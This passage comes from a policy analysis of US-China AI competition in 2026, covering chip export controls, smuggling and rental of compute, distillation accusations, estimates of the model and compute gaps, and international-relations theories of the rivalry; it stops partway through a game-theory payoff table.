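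*Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It says SMIC has an early version of the next-generation 5-nanometre process, and it identifies high-bandwidth memory as the tightest limit on output. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of that memory, so Huawei's production depends heavily on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that is expanding quickly. Futurum expects China to become self-sufficient in ordinary memory by 2027 and in an advanced grade of high-bandwidth memory by 2028. It puts growth in Huawei's chip supply at 13.9 times over nine quarters, or a little over three times a year. Growth at that rate narrows the gap with Nvidia only if Nvidia grows more slowly.

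SMIC's monthly capacity rose from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in the year to September, according to the Chinese state media article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). This total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, including many simple ones, so it is very weak evidence about AI. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

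### State money and the H200 refusal

China was subsidising chips long before Washington restricted them. The government set up its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second phase followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together.

The fund began in 2014, so it cannot have started as a response to the restrictions on Huawei or the October 2022 controls, and it was already growing. Its second phase came months after the Huawei restrictions, and its third came nineteen months after the 2022 controls. That timing is consistent with American pressure leading China to spend more. The controls probably made the fund larger and more urgent, but nobody can say by how much.

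The H200 is a better test of Chinese policy, because Washington relaxed its controls on that chip. Licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. That is about a hundred times the number that a data centre abroad can rent to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence. Yet according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on The New York Times and The Information, Beijing blocked Nvidia imports and pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and on 17 November Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

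Chinese customers wanted American chips but their government obstructed the purchases, so it would be misleading to call this weak demand. An industry analyst told Tao that some Chinese companies had planned to run their models on H200s and now have to revise those plans. Others were paying to use better Nvidia chips abroad.

China's shortage of compute is thus partly its own choice. Beijing is giving up American chips now in the hope of not needing them later, which Rhodium Group calls self-denial. Whatever part US export controls played in creating this policy, relaxing one of them did not end it. This weakens the argument that Washington could keep China dependent by selling it more chips.

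### Smuggled and rented chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls. If each chip takes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Estimates of illegal trade are rough, but if this one is even close, the controls were much weaker in practice than on paper.

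Parekh reports that renting chips abroad became more popular than smuggling them after Washington cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres. These chips were vital to training Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The White House said the company had used banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

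November's remote-access rule targets this route, and companies reacted within days. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

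This is probably the best evidence for the starvation account, because it ties a particular restriction to one company's schedule. But it is a forecast from anonymous sources, and Moonshot still has some access because the rule's grace period runs until February.

### Distillation

Distilling a rival's model requires asking it hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the answers let a company skip a large part of training. The company still needs chips for the rest of the training and to run the finished model.

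American accusations became official in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction the companies responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude (The Next Web, *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*).

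In July the White House made the same accusation about Kimi K3. McGuire notes that the model often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and that its writing resembles Claude's. This suggests distillation, but text that Claude wrote is now all over the internet and could enter training data without any distillation campaign. The blog post *On Kimi K3* says distillation is clearly part of the explanation for the model's abilities, but nowhere near all of it.

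Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of the safeguards, one of The Business Times' sources said, and the new limits on compute could push the release into 2027.

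Two American companies, not a trade restriction, caused this delay when they changed their products to protect their business. They might well have done so without any dispute between the governments. The crackdown and the remote-access rule came within three months of each other, so it will be hard to tell later which slowed Chinese developers more.

### Doing more with less compute

Scarcity may also have led Chinese developers to build more efficient models. GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in late November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's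 to 41% above.

The savings in training look larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out in November 2025. It estimates that OpenAI used about sixteen times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure for training operations speculative, and distillation may account for some of the difference, since a developer that trains its model on another model's answers benefits from the computation used to train that other model.

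Training with little compute isn't unique to China either. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had no shortage of chips, released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that took about as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 140. American companies want efficient methods as much as Chinese companies do, and whoever has more compute can apply the same method on a larger scale.

Economising seems to have limits. Moonshot made Kimi K3 much bigger than its predecessors, and too large to run on a desktop computer. It costs $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text), more than some versions of the leading American models. McGuire concludes that China is keeping its place by becoming more reliant on American technology.

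### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates since 2025 put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mainly in what they measure.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school examinations, where a student's results on many questions give an estimate of both the student's ability and the difficulty of each question. Here the models are the students. The probability that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ is

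p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted abilities for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to five fields, and drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, a gap of that size means GPT-5.5 succeeds more than 90% of the time.

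DeepSeek estimated in its own paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a non-public test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the non-public results deserve more weight. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

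Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the leading American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. It therefore counts from the release of a clearly better American model. When CAISI compares V4 Pro with GPT-5, it counts from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matches, which gives a longer gap.

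Models also come out in jumps, months apart, so the measured lag depends on whether a lagging model is compared with the nearest American model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth curve through all of them, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in ability. Since January 2026, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. But the frontier had been rising by only 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The leaders had evidently sped up, so each month of lag represented a larger gap than before.

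Sources disagreed most about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap had narrowed from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3's hacking skills. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model on average reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, while the leading models did so about 20 times. McGuire infers from this a gap of about six months in cyber capabilities. According to *On Kimi K3*, the model's preliminary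 score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Daily comparison on a combined index |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | Fitted abilities, with some non-public tests |
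| DeepSeek, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | The developer's own assessment |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months | Judgement from launch results |
| McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview | China and the US, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Judgement, partly from government tests |
| DeepSeek researchers, cited by Parekh | China and the US, October 2026 | 3 to 6 months, or 9 without distillation | Internal discussion |

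Measuring the gap between models in percentages can mislead more than measuring it in months. Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) described as near parity. When both models score close to the maximum on a test, a few points can reflect a large difference in ability.

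The trade press reported the nine-month figure from DeepSeek's researchers in late November, in articles such as *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The figure is a forecast that assumes distillation stops completely. It still deserves serious consideration, because the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate to one another how much they relied on American models.

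### The compute gap under two American policies

Estimates of the compute gap vary even more. The United States will own more than 20 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The think tank IFP instead projected how much new compute each country would acquire that year. It found that the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China if no American chips reached China, legally or through smuggling, but less than four times as much if Washington approved the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. Neither estimate includes compute that Chinese companies rent.

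Rhodium Group compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is, under two policy scenarios. Strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x. Under the transactional policy, which lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies, the gap is 7x. For 2030, Rhodium gives separate results for weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

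| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement gives the United States the larger advantage in every column. It could backfire by 2030 only by causing the growth in Chinese chip production that critics fear. In the worst case, it causes that growth and Chinese production would have stayed weak under the transactional policy. Even then, on Rhodium's numbers, the gap in 2030 is 5x under both policies, and strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead for several years before that.

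This comparison ignores that China would be free of American pressure if it made its own chips but not if it rented them, even at the same 5x disadvantage. The figures also stop in 2030, when a strong Chinese chip industry would still be growing. Rhodium considers closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes a prerequisite for either policy, and Washington has so far failed to close them.

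### From a compute ratio to a time lag

A ratio says how much more compute one country has, but the dispute is usually about time. If American compute grows by a factor of G each year, it takes t years to grow by a factor of G^t. The United States therefore had China's present amount of compute t years ago, where G^t = R and R is today's ratio. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln G

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, close to the recent growth rate of the compute used to train frontier models. A ratio of 6 then equals about 1.3 years of growth (ln 6 / ln 4), and a ratio of 12 equals about 1.8. Each doubling of the ratio adds half a year. Rhodium's most extreme result, 17x, equals only about two years, and 3x equals about ten months.

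The estimated lag is sensitive to G, the annual growth factor for compute. If compute grows threefold a year, a 6x gap equals a lag of 1.6 years and a 12x gap equals 2.3 years. Slower growth means a longer lag for the same gap, because the country behind takes longer to reach its rival's current level.

Even at fourfold growth, the calculated lag of 1.3 years is longer than nearly all the measured gaps between models. One reason is that no developer uses a whole country's compute to train one model. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers and run experiments, and a Chinese laboratory can put a larger share of a smaller stock into a single training run. Followers also save compute by learning from the leader's results which approaches work and by training their own models on its answers. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a Chinese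 developer today needs less than an American one needed a year ago to reach the same level.

The model gap also looks smaller than it is because CAISI compares only publicly released models, which leaves out stronger models that American laboratories may be using internally. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends directly on compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with the G7 countries and their partners in models, but well behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

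The measured gap also reflects abilities that China could not easily reproduce alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate homegrown capability, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and similar routes. They want to know how quickly China could catch up if American companies slowed down. Derived capability counts for less in answering that question, because Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy. If these routes close, the gap between models should move towards what the compute ratio implies, though better methods could keep it smaller.

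### Slower models and stronger resolve

Controls can slow China's AI, measured by what its best models can do in a given year, while making the government more determined to do without American chips. That determination shows in how much money and political attention the government gives to domestic supply, and how much performance it will sacrifice to get it.

The evidence on the level of Chinese AI performance suggests that controls slow China down. Even analysts in Chinese state media, who have reason to play down the effect, concede it at the frontier. Xiang told Tao that the performance gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. He argued that China could instead compete on cheap, practical AI, where domestic chips are already good enough for many tasks.

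Beijing's refusal of the H200 is stronger evidence of its resolve than any speech, because it denied Chinese companies compute that they wanted. The controls seem to have justified this resolve to companies that would rather have bought Nvidia chips, but it is less clear that they created it.

Chinese AI researchers do not always share their government's determination. According to Parekh, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. Determination is also no substitute for lithography machines. More money can pay for factories and for training engineers, but China has been trying to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment for many years and still depends on foreign technology for the hardest steps.

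The claim that trade restrictions speed up Chinese AI development is therefore roughly right for chips but, so far, wrong for frontier models. It could become right for models too if domestic chip production grows enough to replace the compute lost to the controls. The clearest sign of this would be a Chinese laboratory training a model near the frontier mainly on Chinese chips. Developers have already adapted DeepSeek V4 Pro to run on Huawei's Ascend processors, but running a finished model is much easier than training one.

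## How each government sees the other

American and Chinese officials both call AI vital to their country's future, but they want different things from it. Washington mostly worries about losing its lead, while Beijing mostly worries that Washington will stop it from catching up. Official strategies are imperfect evidence of intentions, because governments also write them to impress voters, attract investors and tell local officials what to fund. But each government reads the other's documents, so even exaggerated claims affect how they see each other.

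### What Washington wants and fears

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and likens the contest to the space race. It argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. By this definition, a country wins by getting the most people and companies to build on its technology, even if a rival reaches a given level of AI capability first.

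At home, the plan calls for less regulation and faster permits for data centres. Abroad, it proposes selling allies a full package of American chips, models and applications, on the theory that countries unable to buy from the United States will turn to its rivals. To deny adversaries computing power, it suggests location checks on advanced chips, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and tariffs or export rules to punish allies that sell adversaries what American companies may not. The plan also calls for officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and backdoors.

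David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. His statement is quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

American officials have meant different things by winning the AI race. Several of President Biden's advisers worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. Trump's advisers were more divided. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks wanted the world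 to use American technology instead of China's.

These two goals lead to opposite chip policies. If the first country to build AGI wins permanently, every chip sold to China is dangerous, but if the country with the most users wins, selling China a second-best chip may be sensible. This disagreement helps explain why the same government can approve H200 sales to China while restricting chip rentals abroad.

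Official language became more competitive in 2026. Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Although the group's duties include talking to consumers and religious organisations, the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House regards AI as a security matter first. That month the administration also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

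The House Select Committee on China describes China more harshly than the president usually does. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Three days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese officials have some reason to take congressional committees seriously, even though these committees do not run foreign policy, since Congress writes the export control laws and a future president may share Moolenaar's view.

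### What Beijing wants and fears

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China was to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025. The plan set a target of more than a trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030 and described AI as a new focus of international competition. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from this plan.

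The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 focuses more on putting AI to use than on developing AGI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the policy, and describes the policy's most urgent purpose as boosting the economy and coping with demographic problems. The current five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it.

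Chinese planners usually compare AI to earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, has put it in the same class as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can suffer if it falls behind in technologies like these, but getting them first doesn't make it the winner.

Xi's speeches show more of the fear. In March 2023, five months after the first broad chip controls, he told political delegates that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for hardware and software that China could build and control itself, and told officials to concentrate on applications. Both instructions make sense if his main worry is that Chinese industry will come to depend on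 AI that foreigners can switch off.

China's published plans seldom name the United States. Just Security compared the two governments' AI plans of July 2025 and noted that the Chinese one mentioned no other country, while the American one accused China of shaping international rules to its own advantage. The plans differ partly because the Chinese one dealt with global governance and was meant to reassure foreign governments. Xi was much blunter when he spoke to a domestic audience in 2023.

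### Whether Beijing is racing toward superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. If the Chinese government were trying to build it before the United States did, it would probably behave differently than if it mainly wanted better factories and hospitals.

| What a race to superintelligence would probably involve | What China had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
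| Pooling computing power in a national project | No concerted move to centralise it, according to Transformer |
| Buying every advanced chip available | Blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 |
| Setting a target date for AGI | Promised in its five-year plan to explore paths towards it |
| Keeping the best models secret | Let companies release many of them as open-weight models |
| Accepting waste for the sake of speed | Xi asked in July 2025 whether every province needed AI and computing projects |

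China's refusal of the H200 chip is the strongest evidence that Beijing does not expect superintelligence within two or three years. If it did, it would hardly turn down chips that Chinese companies wanted. It might do so if it expected a contest lasting ten or twenty years and wanted a supply that Washington could not cut off.

Other evidence for the industrial view is weaker. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI) with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is not China's biggest spender. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. They think AGI will need a body that interacts with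 the physical world, but companies are training bigger language models despite these doubts.

There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The Politburo told officials in April 2023 to pay attention to developing general AI, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the following month. Both documents used a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so neither proves an interest in superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said more explicitly that they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The size of Kimi K3, and of the model that Z.AI had planned for November, suggests that Chinese laboratories build bigger models whenever they can get the chips.

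The United States has no national superintelligence project either. Its companies are racing, but Rendall and colleagues point out that repeated relaxations of chip controls don't look like the policy of a government determined to win. By the tests in the table, neither government is clearly in such a race. It may be more useful to ask whether Beijing would strongly back its companies if AGI began to look close. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits China, which has a strong manufacturing base and plenty of industry-specific data but few advanced chips. If the chip shortage is part of the reason for this strategy, the strategy could change once Huawei makes enough chips.

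Washington adopted the term "super intelligence" in 2026, which made the question harder to discuss. Trump's executive order of 29 September gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An American promise to lead the world in super intelligence may now refer to chatbots and factory software, or to something much more alarming. The analyst in that article, Jiang Yuhao, was unimpressed by the label and argued in a Chinese policy journal that heavy American spending on AI had produced few productivity gains outside the technology sector. This is only one scholar's opinion, but it shows that not everyone in Chinese policy debates shares the American belief in a decisive prize.

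The Chinese government seems to be prioritising industrial uses of AI while keeping AGI open as an option, though some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI directly. A secret state AGI programme is possible, but one large enough to matter would need so many scarce chips that other Chinese developers would probably notice the shortage.

### Why losing trade makes states hostile

Farrell and Newman disputed the view that trade ties make states careful, and realists have long disputed it too. Realists argue that a state that depends on a rival has reason to want control over what it needs. Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that either view can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A dependent state stays peaceful while it expects trade to continue, but its dependence becomes a reason for hostility if it expects its partner to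 cut it off.

A simplified version of his argument fits in one line. Let B be what a state gains if trade continues, C what it loses if it has come to rely on that trade and the partner then ends it, and p the probability that trade continues. The expected value of trading is

V = pB − (1 − p)C

The expected value of trade is positive only if p, the probability the state assigns to continued trade, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the gain from continued trade and C is the loss from being cut off. If the loss would equal the gain, the state needs to think continued trade more likely than not. If the loss would be three times the gain, it needs to be more than 75% confident. Greater dependence raises C, so a heavily dependent state can turn hostile after a fairly small drop in confidence.

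Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japanese leaders calculated that their reserves would run down within about two years and that their position would only get worse. They decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. Other historians put more weight on the war Japan was already fighting in China, which had prompted much of the American pressure.

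The theory explains China's refusal of the H200 rather well. Washington's reversals over the H20 had already given Chinese officials reason to doubt that any licence would last. If Chinese companies built their software around the H200 and lost access to it, they might be worse off than if they had never bought it, so turning down a good chip could be the cautious choice. A wish to protect Huawei from competition would also explain the refusal, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say which motive mattered more.

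### How each side misreads the other

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders who know their own intentions are defensive tend to assume that their rivals know it too. When a rival objects to a new weapon or restriction, they conclude that the rival must have aggressive plans, since a peaceful country would have nothing to fear. The rival reasons the same way, so each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of hostile intent.

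Jervis described a second error that makes the first one worse. Leaders tend to think a rival is more united and more calculating than it is, because they see the confusion, bargaining and accident behind their own decisions but only the results of the rival's.

He did not think every conflict was a misunderstanding. Some states really are aggressive, and reassuring them invites more aggression, as Britain and France found with Hitler. Firmness works against such a state but frightens a defensive one, which concessions would calm. A government that misjudges which kind of rival it faces will therefore make things worse with a policy it believes is prudent. Much of the American argument about China is over which kind of state it is.

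### One rule seen from two capitals

The two theories explain the remote-access rule of November 2026 differently. Moolenaar said the rule closed a loophole China had exploited for years and would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification, Xinhua reported. The Commerce Ministry complained of arbitrary interference in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times.

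When a Chinese company rents computers containing American chips from a company in a third country, such as Malaysia, the two governments disagree even about who the parties are. American officials see a Chinese laboratory using American chips, and think they are protecting their own technology. Chinese officials see a deal between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one, to which the United States is not a party. Both descriptions are accurate as far as they go, so each side can easily believe it is defending itself.

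The timing makes Jervis's second error more likely. A suspicious observer in Beijing could take a rule issued just before the Shenzhen summit for calculated pressure, but the rule followed the Megaspeed reports and what seems to have been a quarrel between departments in Washington. Similarly, American officials may see Chinese laboratories' overseas rentals as a state plan, although Moonshot and others had strong commercial reasons to look for chips wherever they could find them.

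But misperception explains only part of this dispute. Moolenaar also praised the rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race". Chinese officials have good reason to believe that Washington wants to keep China behind, since American officials have often said so. The Americans were also right that Chinese companies were using restricted chips abroad. Each side is more likely to misjudge what the other would do if it succeeded, such as whether an American lead would permanently limit China's development, or whether China wants AI mainly for military purposes.

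Under Copeland's theory, one would expect a harsher Chinese response than the one that came. The rule lowered Chinese expectations of getting foreign compute, on which several leading laboratories depended. Beijing threatened countermeasures but asked Washington to return to consultation, and then kept exporting its minerals. This is consistent with the theory, because expectations for trade in general had improved since the tariff cuts in September, and a hard response would have put that improvement at risk. But the theory gives no clear way to weigh a worse outlook for chips against a better one for everything else. If the truce lapses in January 2027 while the chip rule stays, both outlooks will worsen, and China's response will be a clearer test of the theory.

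### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the most common account of the rivalry is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In that account, China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting geopolitical dominance. He accepts that some of the people promoting it believe it, but says many also gain from it.

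One of his co-authors presented much of the supporting evidence in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety-testing bill would let China take the lead. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in the same period.

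Arbel and Tokson noted in Lawfare in May 2026 that lobbyists used the same argument to support a moratorium on state AI laws. The two also object to the idea of a race, because armed forces accumulate capabilities indefinitely, with no finish line, and rivals can copy or distil much of what the leader learns.

Companies have invoked competition with China to support opposite policies. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Anthropic has cited the danger from China in calling for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Such arguments are therefore weak evidence of what China is doing.

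People who profit from warning about China's AI may exaggerate, but their claims can still be true and need to be checked. China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, and in its 2019 defence white paper it said that warfare was becoming "intelligentised", a term for the military use of AI. China's best models trail America's by months, and the most capable of them could help with cyberattacks whatever Beijing plans to do about superintelligence. Even Graylin, who doubts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that there is a finish line with a permanent prize, accepts that the competition and the risks are real.

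This reply rebuts the view that the rivalry is only rhetoric, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than that. China can compete hard in chips, standards and military technology without trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence that it is racing to superintelligence is thin, which weakens the case for skipping safety tests to stop China getting there first, but not the case for keeping advanced chips from the Chinese armed forces.

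His phrase "almost entirely" is harder to defend now than when he wrote it, given what Chinese executives have since said about superintelligence. He also warns that the story could become self-fulfilling, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. There is no good evidence yet that this insistence has changed Chinese policy, but it may have weakened some of the people arguing for caution. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House released its Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

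## How mutual fear can produce a race

Two governments can end up in a race even if each understands the other perfectly. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to the lack of an authority above states that could enforce agreements. Each state must therefore protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right about the German fleet but had overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

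AI is prone to this problem because a model that helps a country find and repair flaws in its own software can also find flaws in a rival's. A government that buys such a model for defence cannot easily prove that it will use the model only for that purpose.

How much mutual fear matters depends on what a state would lose by holding back while its rival did not. Jervis considered the fear of that loss the main force behind the security dilemma. When American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement about racing China in AI is also about how much the United States would lose by coming second.

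### When racing is the best choice

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that powerful countries should race, which they represent with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
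| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so in this prisoner's dilemma both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose that racing by either country also risks a disaster that would hurt both, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. If that risk takes 2 points off every outcome in which anybody races, the table changes:

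| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

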